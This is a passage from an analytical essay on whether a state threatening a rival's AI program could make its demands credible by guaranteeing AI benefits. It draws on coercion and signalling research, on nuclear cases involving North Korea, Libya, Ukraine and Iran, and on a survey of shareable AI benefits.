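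On balance, Chinese superiority made respondents more willing to concede, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the promise. Cebul and colleagues warn against generalising from this. The typical respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so the threat had plenty of room to become more convincing. If the target already believes the threat, as a government does when its data centres have just been sabotaged, extra power may do little except make the promise less believable.

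The survey is weaker evidence about leaders than about the public. Cebul and colleagues argue that experienced officials think further ahead than ordinary citizens and so should pay more attention to what happens after a concession. Respondents who most resembled policymakers also gave similar answers. This is a fair argument that the effects run in the same direction among leaders, but it can't show how large they are.

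Respondents also had much less at stake than a government deciding whether to give up its best AI work. They were deciding whether the United States should concede islands that another country administers, and nothing happened to them if they chose badly. A government giving up its best AI work would be risking its economy and perhaps its survival. The survey also doesn't test a benefit guarantee, because no version of the scenario offered the United States anything in return for conceding.

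A good record may also be less useful with AI than the survey implies. Cebul and colleagues accept that evidence of limited aims cannot settle a dispute when the danger comes from a future change in incentives. A state may have behaved well for decades because its rivals could resist it, and no state has a record of how it behaves with a decisive lead in AI. Cebul and colleagues also suspect that assurances matter most when the next demand would resemble the present one, because a concession then shows how the target will respond next time. Demands to limit AI are likely to recur in this way, because any limit set today will need revising as the technology advances.

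### Three promises in one offer

A coercer usually promises that compliance will end the punishment. A benefit guarantee adds a promise that AI services or money will arrive. It also depends on a third promise, which the coercer may never state, that it will not later use its lead in AI against the target.

Pauly's distinctions explain the difference between these promises. The promise to stop attacking is what Pauly calls "the conditionality of the stick", and the promise of benefits is a carrot. The promise about the lead is closest to what Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, calls reassurance of an adversary, which amounts to telling it "I mean you no harm". That message is hard to reconcile with a threat to sabotage the adversary's data centres.

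A coercer could keep its promise of benefits and break its other promises. Suppose it always provides the model access it agreed to, and an auditor could confirm this. In the second year, a new government in the coercing state still decides that the target's chip factories are themselves a danger and sabotages them. By the fifth year, the coercer's own AI has given it far better weapons, and it uses them to settle a border dispute on its terms.

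Delivering the promised benefits can even give the coercing state a new way to apply pressure later. An 1876 trade agreement left sugar growers in Hawaii, then an independent kingdom, dependent on American buyers. Pauly recounts that when the agreement came up for renewal, the United States used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

Benefits can also fail to arrive for reasons unrelated to the bargain. In August 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil revenue in exchange for five American detainees. Iran freed them, and the money reached an account in Qatar. Then Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it.

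The target can check some of these promises much sooner than others. It will know within days if model access stops working. Sabotage is harder to confirm, because a failed training run or a fire in a data centre may be an accident. The target can test the promise about the lead only once the lead is large enough to be dangerous, and by then the target may be unable to resist. Years of reliable service would therefore give the target good evidence about the service, but much less evidence about whether the coercer will attack or dominate it.

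In the earlier example, sabotage was 95% likely after defiance and 60% likely after compliance, and the target preferred to defy because it expected to lose 95 by defying and 100 by complying. If it expects AI benefits worth 15, its expected loss from complying falls to 85, so it complies. But if it also sees a 20% chance that the coercer will later use its lead to do another 100 of damage, which the target could have prevented by keeping its own program, its expected loss from complying rises to 105 and it defies again.

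In the book, Pauly is sceptical that payments can solve the problem, because "bribes (carrots) do not address the sources of suspicion". Pauly is more hopeful in the paper on Korea, arguing that offering a carrot can persuade the target that punishment is avoidable, especially if the coercer suffers at home for making the offer. The two views are compatible if the target learns more from the coercer's willingness to make the payment than from the payment itself.

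### What the target can learn from an offer

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd shows that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Kydd relates this result to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use a two-round game to explain the reasoning. A benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, while a hostile state would rather exploit it. Either type loses the same amount if it cooperates and the other side doesn't. But a hostile state also gives up a chance to exploit its partner whenever it cooperates, so it sacrifices more by cooperating than a benign state does.

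If the stakes in the first round are very low, the hostile state will cooperate to lull its partner before the more important second round. If they are very high, even a benign state will be afraid to cooperate. In between, the model predicts a range of stakes at which only benign states cooperate, however little trust there was to begin with. Access to an outdated AI model would probably be too small a concession to distinguish a well-meaning coercer from a hostile one. The weights of the coercer's best AI model (the numbers anyone would need to run it) might be too dangerous for either kind of coercer to give away.

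How much an offer reassures the target depends on its terms. Suppose the coercer is drawn at random from 100, of which 30 have limited aims and 70 want dominance, so the target starts out 30% sure that the coercer's aims are limited. If 90% of the limited coercers and 60% of the dominance-seekers would make a certain offer, then 27 limited coercers and 42 dominance-seekers make it. A target that receives the offer should now be about 39% sure that it faces a limited coercer (27 of 69). If the terms bind the coercer so tightly that only 10% of dominance-seekers would accept them, but the same 27 limited coercers still would, then just 7 dominance-seekers make the offer and the target's confidence rises to about 79% (27 of 34).

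The second result assumes that tighter terms deter only coercers with bad intentions. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this is often untrue. Hands-tying signals hurt a state only if it breaks its word, so an honest state loses nothing by sending them. Threats often work this way, because a leader who makes one in public looks weak after backing down. Other signals hurt the sender immediately, even if it is honest. Most reassurances are at least partly of this kind. For example, a state that cuts its forces to reassure one rival becomes more vulnerable to the others.

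In the example, suppose the tighter terms also deter most coercers with limited aims, so that only 9 of the 30 make the offer. Seven dominance-seekers make it too, so the target's confidence rises to just 56%. To the target, the 21 limited coercers that made no offer now look much like the 63 dominance-seekers that also made none.

Public promises are a weak substitute. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all. A president who announced that a rival would always have access to American AI might lose little support at home by cutting it off, and might even gain some.

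The target also has to estimate how likely a dominance-seeker would be to make the offer, and Yoder gives reasons to think it quite likely. A rising state gains a great deal by looking harmless until it is strong enough to stop pretending. States can also misrepresent their reasons for acting, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it said that it wanted only to unite ethnic Germans. A coercer could likewise cite safety when its real aim was to hold back a rival's economy.

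People may also learn less from a good signal than the arithmetic justifies. Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money, and collected 8,046 observations. Costlier signals were more informative, as the theory predicts. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were a fifth of the second-round stakes, and nearly 85% when the first-round stakes were twice the second-round stakes.

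But trust grew more slowly than the model predicted. Even when players began with a two-in-three chance of facing a benign partner, pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round at most 54% of the time. When the chance was one in three, close to the 30% in the example, they cooperated only 20% to 40% of the time even at intermediate stakes, where the signal should have worked best. Yoder and Haynes allow that policymakers may reason more carefully than the students who played. But the students knew the exact odds and payoffs and had no history of hostility, which should have made trust easier for them than for rival governments.

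### Reassuring without looking weak

A coercer that offers benefits to a state it is threatening may seem reluctant to carry out the threat. The target might then hold out for better terms or continue its project. Yoder argues that the coercer should appear somewhere between friendly and hostile. The target should conclude that the coercer cares enough about this demand to act on it, but doesn't want so much that concessions are pointless. This probably means making both the threat and the benefits depend on the same observable act, such as letting inspectors confirm that a project has stopped. An offer that begins before the target has done anything is easier to mistake for reluctance to carry out the threat.

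The survey by Cebul and colleagues gives this answer some support. China's record of restraint made its assurance more believable without making its threat less believable, which suggests that the assurance dilemma has exceptions. A record of keeping past bargains may be less likely to weaken a threat than a concession made during a crisis, though the survey did not examine such concessions.

Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, conclude that assurances are needed only when war would follow without them. A shift in power is one of the conditions that can lead to such a war, and a contest over AI could easily cause such a shift. A state that expects to fall permanently behind if it complies has a reason to fight or race while it still can, and a more frightening threat does not remove that reason.

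According to Pauly, scholars generally find that carrots make diplomacy more likely to succeed, even though they may reveal a lack of resolve or let the other side take advantage. Pauly recommends small steps that each side reciprocates, and warns against carrots that shift the balance of power, because these make future promises harder to trust. For AI, this advice conflicts with the logic of costly signals. Access to a model that the coercer can switch off at any time would not shift the balance of power much, but a coercer bent on dominance could offer it almost as readily as one with limited aims, so the offer would reveal little about the coercer's aims.

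## What happened when nuclear coercion came with offers of benefits?

No government has guaranteed a rival access to AI while threatening its AI program. But the United States has threatened North Korea, Libya and Iran over their nuclear programs while offering them reactors, fuel or money to give the programs up. Ukraine fits less well, because it inherited its weapons from the Soviet Union and faced diplomatic and economic pressure more than any threat of air strikes. The case is still useful because Ukraine received reactor fuel roughly on schedule, and Russia, which sent the fuel, later invaded it.

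### North Korea's late reactors

In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration sought United Nations sanctions, and the Pentagon drew up plans to strike the site. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and returned with the outline of a deal, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework.

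North Korea promised to freeze the reactor, its plutonium plant and two larger reactors under construction, and eventually to dismantle them all. In return, the United States promised to arrange the construction of two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. Until the first one was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the energy it said it was giving up. The United States also promised to move towards normal relations and to formally assure North Korea that it would not attack it with nuclear weapons.

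The freeze took effect within weeks and lasted eight years. The benefits came more slowly. Opponents of the deal won control of Congress in November 1994, and the oil often arrived late because the funding was late. South Korea and Japan paid for most of the work on the reactors. North Korea caused some of the delay itself. Work on the project stalled in 1996, for example, after a North Korean submarine on a spying mission ran aground on the South Korean coast. The builders didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002.

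Two months later, American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly trying to enrich uranium, a separate route to the bomb. The oil shipments stopped in November, and the half-built reactors never produced electricity. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the nuclear treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

North Korea's foreign ministry argued in October 2002 that the United States had broken the agreement first. It said that work on the reactors had barely started and that President George W. Bush had placed the country in an "axis of evil". Pauly notes that some scholars also blame the failure on slow progress with the reactors, but says North Korea "cheated anyway". Its interest in enrichment dated from the 1990s, when the oil was still arriving. Perhaps its leaders never meant to give up nuclear weapons, or perhaps they doubted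 the American promise and wanted a fallback. American officials would have seen the same secret program in either case, and finding it gave them good reason to stop providing the benefits.

Even so, the agreement stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, and in return North Korea received only some oil and construction work that was never finished. In 2019 the Trump administration tried again, offering aid, investment and sanctions relief in return for denuclearisation. North Korea, which by then had tested six bombs and had much more to give up, refused.

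### Paid first, attacked later

Libya had been under American sanctions for many years when it approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the United States and Britain invaded Iraq. That October, the two countries arranged the seizure of a Libya-bound ship carrying parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In December, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Libyan officials presented this as a free choice and said their country had more to gain from economic development than from weapons.

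American aircraft began carrying the nuclear equipment away within weeks. Washington lifted most of its trade sanctions during 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Gaddafi's government still thought it had received too little in return. In November 2009 it delayed its last shipment of highly enriched uranium for several weeks, and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam complained to American diplomats about the rewards.

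In March 2011 the United States, Britain, France and other countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces, which were attacking an uprising. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. The governments that intervened said they were protecting civilians, and nobody in 2003 had promised to help Gaddafi survive a revolt. But within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 bargain as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Iran with Gaddafi, who had packed up his nuclear equipment and handed it to the West.

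Khamenei's government nevertheless signed its own nuclear deal four years later. Pauly takes this as evidence that determined diplomacy can overcome a bad reputation. Iranian leaders may also have thought that Iran was stronger than Libya, or that their need for sanctions relief outweighed the risk of a later betrayal.

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow kept the codes needed to use them. The United States and Russia wanted the warheads removed and made clear that Ukraine would be isolated and short of aid if it kept them. Ukraine's parliament asked for compensation and security guarantees. In January 1994 the presidents of the three countries agreed that, within ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia and Russia would send Ukraine 100 tonnes of fuel for its nuclear power stations, which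 supplied about a third of its electricity. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to help pay for the exchange.

Ukraine received the reactor fuel over the same months that it gave up the warheads, so either side could have stopped if the other did. The last warheads left in mid-1996. The United States, Britain and Russia had also pledged, in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, to respect Ukraine's borders and not use force against it. Russia broke that pledge when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. By then Ukraine's reactors had long since burned the fuel, so Ukraine kept all of that benefit, but the fuel gave it no protection against Russia.

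### Iran and the deal of 2015

Iran is the closest case to the AI proposal, because its dispute with the United States has been partly about whether it may produce its own nuclear fuel or must rely on others for it. Enriching uranium for fuel can also yield bomb material, so the United States has repeatedly offered Iran fuel in place of enrichment. Iran has repeatedly refused to depend on these offers.

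In October 2009 the United States, France and Russia proposed that Iran send 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium abroad and receive fuel for a research reactor in Tehran about a year later. Iran accepted in principle and then asked for a simultaneous exchange on its own soil, because it did not trust the others to deliver once its uranium was gone. The plan collapsed, and Iran began enriching uranium to 20% itself.

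Sanctions then became much harsher. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and most Iranian banks lost access to the international payments network. Israel and the United States said they might use force. Then, in August 2013, American officials offered to let Iran keep a limited enrichment capacity under a deal. According to Pauly, the offer helped speed up the secret talks that led to the agreement of July 2015. It was not the only cause, since Iranians had also just elected a president who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation.

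Under the 2015 agreement, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, enough for a power station, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium abroad. In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed these steps, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted most nuclear-related sanctions.

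Iran's oil exports roughly doubled within about a year. But the many American sanctions that concerned terrorism, missiles or human rights stayed in force. Large European banks, some of which had paid heavy fines for earlier dealings with Iran, mostly avoided new ones. In April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank said the country had gained "almost nothing" from its new access to the world's banks. Airbus and Boeing agreed to sell Iran's national airline about 180 aircraft between them, but it had received only three, all from Airbus, by the time the United States left the agreement.

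Pauly points out a difference between force and sanctions that helps explain the shortfall. A coercer can often spare a target from attack by doing nothing, but it has to act to lift sanctions already in place. In this case it also had to persuade banks and aircraft makers to do business with the target, and companies that expected the sanctions to return had good reason to wait.

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying, and restored the sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, hoping Europe would make up the loss, and then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade. Although the restored sanctions were about as painful as those that had produced the 2015 deal, Iran would not make another one. Pauly attributes this to Iran's expectation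 that the United States would break its word again.

### A consortium, then free fuel

Trump wrote to Khamenei in March 2025 proposing new negotiations and warning of military action if they failed. He reportedly demanded that Iran end all enrichment within two months, in return for normal relations and an end to sanctions. Khamenei at first resisted, but reportedly agreed to talks after advisers warned that war and a worsening economy could bring down the government. Iran therefore entered negotiations mainly because of the threat.

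The two sides discussed several ways for Iran to have nuclear energy. Iran suggested building at least 19 more reactors and said the work could help revive the American nuclear industry. In May the United States proposed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and its Arab neighbours. Iran was willing to consider a consortium only if it could keep enriching uranium at home. In early June Khamenei rejected the American proposal as contrary to national self-reliance.

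Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next round of talks was due. The United States joined on 22 June and bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. A few days later, CNN reported that American officials had discussed helping Iran get up to $30 billion, mostly from Arab governments, for a civilian nuclear program without enrichment. Trump called the report a hoax.

Talks resumed in February 2026, while the United States assembled a large force of ships and aircraft near Iran. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt later said the United States had offered to lift sanctions, supply nuclear fuel and support a joint civil nuclear program with American investment if Iran permanently dismantled its enrichment plants, Iran International reported in March. The offer was close to a benefit guarantee, with nuclear fuel in place of AI services.

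American officials described the terms differently. The American envoy Steve Witkoff said on Fox News that the two sides had discussed a ten-year halt to enrichment, during which the United States would pay for the fuel, according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*. But Faucon, Ward and Holliday (2026) reported in *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* that American negotiators wanted permanent limits. They also wanted Iran to destroy its three main nuclear sites and hand its remaining enriched uranium to the United States. The difference matters because after ten years Iran could have judged the supplier's record and resumed enrichment if the fuel had not come, a choice that a permanent ban would have removed.

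Iran refused the offer of free fuel. In *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, Davenport (2026), of the Arms Control Association, draws on recordings and transcripts of Witkoff's briefings to reporters. Witkoff said the Iranians had called the offer "an assault on our dignity" and insisted on their right to enrich. He concluded that they had only ever wanted enrichment, because a country that needed only medical isotopes would have taken the fuel.

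Davenport thinks the refusal was predictable. Iran regards enrichment as a matter of sovereignty and as a right under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also had little reason to trust a supplier that had abandoned the 2015 deal and joined an attack on Iran during negotiations. The American side apparently didn't explain how the promise would work, either. If the fuel came from the United States, the two governments would first need a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could block.

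Witkoff overestimated how much Iran's refusal of the fuel revealed about whether it wanted the option of a bomb. Suppose he initially put the chance that it did at 50%. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a government that wanted the option would refuse the fuel 95% of the time, and that one that didn't, but had been bombed by the supplier eight months earlier, would refuse 80% of the time. The refusal should then have raised his estimate only to about 54%. A coercer that treats its own offer as a test of the target's honesty can easily convince itself that it should attack. The White House did cite the rejected offer afterwards to justify the war, with Leavitt saying, "They refused to say yes to peace."

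Witkoff was also suspicious because Iran had stored seven or eight years' worth of fuel for the Tehran reactor. The United States had supplied that reactor in the 1960s and stopped fuelling it after the 1979 revolution. Davenport suggests that earlier trouble getting fuel may partly explain the large reserve, and notes that inspectors had recorded it openly. The reserve held 45.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, too little for a bomb even if Iran had enriched it further. A country that has lost a supplier will tend to stockpile, and the stockpile can then look like preparation for building a weapon.

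Iran made a counter-offer at the last round of talks, in Geneva on 26 February. According to Davenport's reconstruction from officials' accounts, Iran would stop enriching uranium for several years and then resume on a scale set by its planned research reactors. It would not accumulate enriched uranium in the gas form needed for further enrichment, and inspectors would have broad access. Iran also offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60%. Davenport considers the proposal too weak to reliably prevent Iran from building a weapon, because it allowed enrichment up to 20% with advanced centrifuges, but she thinks it was an opening bid.

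Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, spoke of "significant progress", according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). A senior American official, quoted in L'Orient Today's *US accuses Iran of 'games and tricks' in nuclear talks*, said Iran had aimed to preserve its ability to enrich uranium. The negotiators had agreed to hold technical talks on 2 March, but the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, killing Khamenei in the opening strikes. Davenport believes that Trump had probably decided on war by the end of the Geneva round, and that only complete capitulation would have prevented it. If so, the offer of fuel was never fairly tested, because Iran could not have avoided the attack by accepting the fuel and bargaining over the other terms.

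### The memorandum of June 2026

The fighting paused in April, after Iran had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The United States then blockaded Iran's ports. In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum that promised Iran far more than fuel. American officials read the text aloud to reporters while Iran had still not officially released it, according to CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S*.

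In the version Naharnet published as *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), both sides declared the war over and promised not to attack or threaten each other. The United States would end its blockade within 30 days, permit Iranian oil exports at once and release frozen funds. It would work with regional partners to draw up a plan worth at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction and development. It would also end all sanctions on a schedule set in a final deal, which the two sides had 60 days to negotiate.

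Iran would help commercial ships pass safely through the strait and leave its nuclear program unchanged while the talks continued. It reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides left enrichment for later, but they agreed that Iran's enriched uranium would at least be diluted on site under international supervision. This was a large change from February, when Washington wanted the uranium handed over and the plants destroyed.

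The order of events also favoured Iran, which would begin to see some benefits before it discussed its nuclear concessions. Talks on the final deal would start only once the ceasefire, the oil waivers, the release of funds, the reopening of the strait and the lifting of the blockade were under way. The largest sum, $300 billion, was the least certain, because the United States had promised to develop a plan for it but had not said who would pay.

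On 22 June, the United States announced a 60-day suspension of its oil sanctions on Iran. Shalal and Gardner (2026) reported in *Analysis-Undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't be easy or quick* that the suspension could bring Iran billions of dollars, but that undoing four decades of restrictions might take years.

The suspension lasted about two weeks. In early July the United States accused Iran of attacking commercial ships in the strait, launched new strikes and revoked permission for the oil sales, according to Raufoglu's *US Strikes Iran, Revokes Oil License As Cease-Fire Wobbles*. IANS reported in *Iran accuses US of violating June MoU after sanctions relief reversal* (2026) that Iran's foreign ministry called the revocation a "clear violation" of the memorandum. The ministry said Iran had tried in good faith to meet its obligations and that the United States had already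 broken the agreement several times, directly and through Israel's actions in Lebanon.

Each government could point to a clause that the other had broken. The memorandum covered Lebanon and safe passage for ships as well as oil sales, so it could fail in many ways. Iran lost the oil waiver over a shipping dispute, without any finding that it had broken its nuclear commitments. An AI guarantee would run the same risk if the coercer could suspend access over a dispute about trade or territory.

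The United States resumed its blockade in mid-July, and the deadline for a final deal passed on 17 August. In early December 2026 the strait was still largely closed. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month before the war to five or six a day, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) said the war had "no end in sight".

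Mediators, chiefly from Qatar, are still at work. In *An Iran-US deal is still possible*, Higashi (2026), a mediation specialist at Sophia University, describes the main obstacle as a disagreement over sequence. The United States wants to settle everything in "one big shot", including the strait, inspections and the enriched uranium. Iran prefers the step-by-step approach of the June memorandum, and says that if it must concede everything at once, it wants its frozen money and the end of sanctions at the same time. Higashi doubts that Trump could accept all that in a single deal. He also suspects that Trump has lost interest in the memorandum because both parties in Congress disliked it.

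Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says his country does not trust the United States. In Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), he says Washington could earn that trust by meeting Iran's seven demands or by taking smaller confidence-building steps first. He has also said these demands come from the June memorandum. Iran evidently still wants the benefits it was promised in June but objects to conceding first and waiting for them.

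Iran is also keeping its enriched uranium, which is its main bargaining asset. In November the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council repeated that the country would not send the uranium abroad under any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Diluting it at home, as the memorandum proposed, would leave Iran with the material and some chance of enriching it again if the United States reneged.

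### Speed, revocability and fear

Prompt delivery helped, but it didn't guarantee a lasting settlement. Ukraine received its fuel as it gave up its warheads, and both sides completed the exchange. Libya waited between a few months and two and a half years for its main rewards. North Korea waited nearly eight years for the first concrete to be poured for its promised reactors, which gave both governments time to change leaders and lose patience. Iran's oil revenue recovered quickly in 2016, but most of the investment that might have won over more Iranians had not arrived when the United States withdrew.

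This favours a benefit that the recipient can use at once. AI services have an advantage over reactors here, since a government could open access to an existing model in days. But, as Justen warned, access is also easy to withdraw. The United States could not take back fuel that Ukraine had burned or oil that North Korea had used, but it cancelled in one step the waiver that let Iran sell oil. Of the nuclear benefits, that waiver is most like access to a model over a network, because its value lay entirely in future use.

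A target can protect itself by keeping the means to resume what it stopped. North Korea restarted its reactor within months of its deal collapsing in 2002, and Iran was exceeding the limits of the 2015 deal about a year after the American withdrawal. Libya and Ukraine gave up more than they could recover. Both were later attacked by governments that had rewarded them for doing so, and leaders elsewhere have noticed. Keeping the programs might not have saved either country, since Libya was years away from a bomb and Ukraine could not readily have used the warheads on its soil. Keeping its uranium did not protect Iran, which also had no bomb and was attacked twice.

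The benefits did not remove the target's main fear, except perhaps in Iran in 2013. North Korea feared an American attack or the collapse of its government, Ukraine feared Russia, and Gaddafi feared losing power. Reactors, fuel and trade met economic needs but did not make any of these governments much safer. In 2013, the United States offered to let Iran keep some enrichment, which directly addressed Iran's objection to dependence and led to the most detailed agreement of the group. Later offers to replace enrichment with a consortium and free fuel failed.

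Whether an offer of AI's benefits would work depends largely on what the target fears most. A share of the benefits would ease a fear of permanent poverty better than reactor fuel eased Ukraine's fear of Russia, but it would do little to ease a fear of the coercer's lead in AI. Iran's reaction suggests that a government may also want to make the product itself, out of pride and a desire for independence, and be insulted by an offer to supply it free.

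### What a handful of cases can support

Broader research is more favourable to combining rewards with threats than these histories might suggest. In *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), the political scientist Rupal Mehta concluded that states are most likely to give up nuclear weapons programs when the United States offers rewards and also threatens force. This fits the first halves of the Libyan and Iranian histories. But stopping a program is easier than reaching a settlement that lasts. Libya counts as a success because it gave up its program, although its example later made it harder to persuade other governments to disarm.

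There are few cases. Pauly counts at least 21 times that states have threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and only some of these involved a substantial offer of benefits. Several of the offers described here involved Iran, and they are not independent, because each failure affected how Iran judged the next proposal.

Coercers also choose when to make offers. They may offer rewards mainly to targets that have resisted threats alone, which would make rewards look less effective than they are. Or they may offer them when a target already seems ready to settle, as Libya did in 2003, which would make rewards look more effective than they are. The effect of rewards is also hard to separate from that of threats, because the same governments usually received both and because sanctions relief is both a reward and the end of a punishment.

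North Korea, Libya, Iran and Ukraine were all much weaker than the United States, and three of them were under sanctions that badly damaged their economies. China, the state most likely to be offered a guarantee of AI's benefits, has the world's second-largest economy, nuclear weapons and advanced AI companies of its own. It would need the reward less and be better able to retaliate if the coercer broke its word. The coercer might therefore have more reason to keep its promises than the United States had with Libya or Iran, but it would also have to offer much more.

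## Which AI benefits could be offered to a rival?

A guarantee to China would have to be worth much more than the fuel and trade the United States offered Libya and Iran. But the AI benefits a rival would value most would often help it rebuild the program it had just given up.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* sorts the benefits that could be shared into three groups: the resources for building AI (chips, data, skilled people and training methods), access to finished AI systems, and the money those systems earn. The paper mostly concerns poorer countries and discusses rivals only briefly. If the United States came to dominate AI, it might offer competing states restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. The researchers expect this to raise greater political and security difficulties than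 sharing with other countries.

Justen instead distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient relative to the giver. The distinction is blurry because a large enough benefit of any kind becomes a source of power.

### Money, medicines and narrow models

Money is the benefit least tied to AI. A government could tax its AI companies and send part of the revenue abroad, or buy shares in them and pass on the dividends. Companies could also pay directly. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI developers would promise to donate part of their profits once these passed a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's output. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, so they may prefer it to goods of the same value.

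Voters in the paying country may object. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and that money was for poor countries, not strategic rivals. Companies may not be reliable donors either. OpenAI once capped its investors' profits, with any excess going to a nonprofit, but later dropped the cap.

Large payments would also affect the balance of power. If AI made a $30 trillion American economy 10% larger, the gain would be $3 trillion a year. A tenth of that gain would be $300 billion, roughly China's official defence budget. The recipient could spend the money on chips and engineers for the AI program it had promised to limit.

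Finished products are safer to give. AI might help produce new medicines, cleaner energy or better warnings of natural disasters, and a country that has learned to make a drug can keep making it if the deal collapses. These products would do almost nothing for a forbidden AI program. But a rival given only these products would lack the AI workers that could make its whole economy more productive, which is the loss its leaders are likely to fear.

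Narrow models, which do one kind of task such as managing supply chains, fall in between. Evaluators can test them more thoroughly than general models, and sharing them reveals less about how to build a general model. The defensive models that Justen would share might protect against cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some defensive technology is still dangerous to share. For example, a country with much better missile defences might worry less about nuclear retaliation.

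### Access to general models

General models can do many kinds of work, so they probably account for most of AI's economic value. The simplest way to share one is through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model over a network. The coercer keeps the model on its own computers and can adjust almost every term of the service. Justen suggests offering a model one to three generations behind the best. The coercer could train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen its answers, and monitor how people use it. It could also limit the model's speed or the number of copies running at once.

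The coercer could end the service within hours. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026), Anthropic took its new model Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, three days after launch, when a letter from the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it.

Many of these protections make access less valuable to the target. A model that refuses advanced chemistry questions is of little use to a chemical company, and limiting the number of copies limits how much work the model can do. Close monitoring also lets the coercer read what the target's companies and ministries ask the model.

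The value of an older model depends on what the target could use instead. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A year-old American model might therefore offer China nothing new when the agreement began, but access to such models would become more valuable if the agreement lasted. Suppose China started six months behind and froze its most advanced work while American models kept improving. After three years, a year-old American model would be two and a half years of progress ahead of China's own.

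*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes a scenario in which a rival might receive older models. An American company, working with its government, builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments agree to slow American development and let China verify the slowdown. China might also receive the previous generation of models or a share of American growth. If the United States were the one coercing China, its guarantee could leave out the American slowdown, although China might want that more than the models.

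### Chips, weights and votes

China seems to have good models but too few chips to run them for everyone who could use them. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

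The coercer could supply inference compute, meaning chips that run existing models, while trying to prevent the target from training new ones. Renting the chips through a cloud service would let the coercer monitor the kind of work they do and cut off access, whereas the target could keep using chips it had bought after the agreement ended. Future chips might have built-in limits on training, but researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI say this needs substantial further research.

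Handing over a model's weights would give the target much more control. It could run the model without permission, remove its safeguards and train it for new purposes, and the coercer could never be sure of recovering every copy. The target would still need chips to run the model, so weights are more valuable, and more dangerous to give, when they come with compute.

A say in decisions could be worth little or a great deal. The coercer might only let the target's scientists suggest safety tests or join an AI ethics committee, or it could give the target a veto over training or deploying the coercer's most powerful models. Justen counts such a veto as power-sharing, along with sharing the weights of the most advanced models and offensive military technology.

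These are rough judgments for a target that, like China, has capable AI companies but too few chips.

| Benefit | Value to the target | Can the coercer take it back? | Help to a forbidden AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or a share of profits | Flexible, but leaves a technological gap | It can stop future payments, but not easily recover past ones | Indirect, since money buys chips and engineers |
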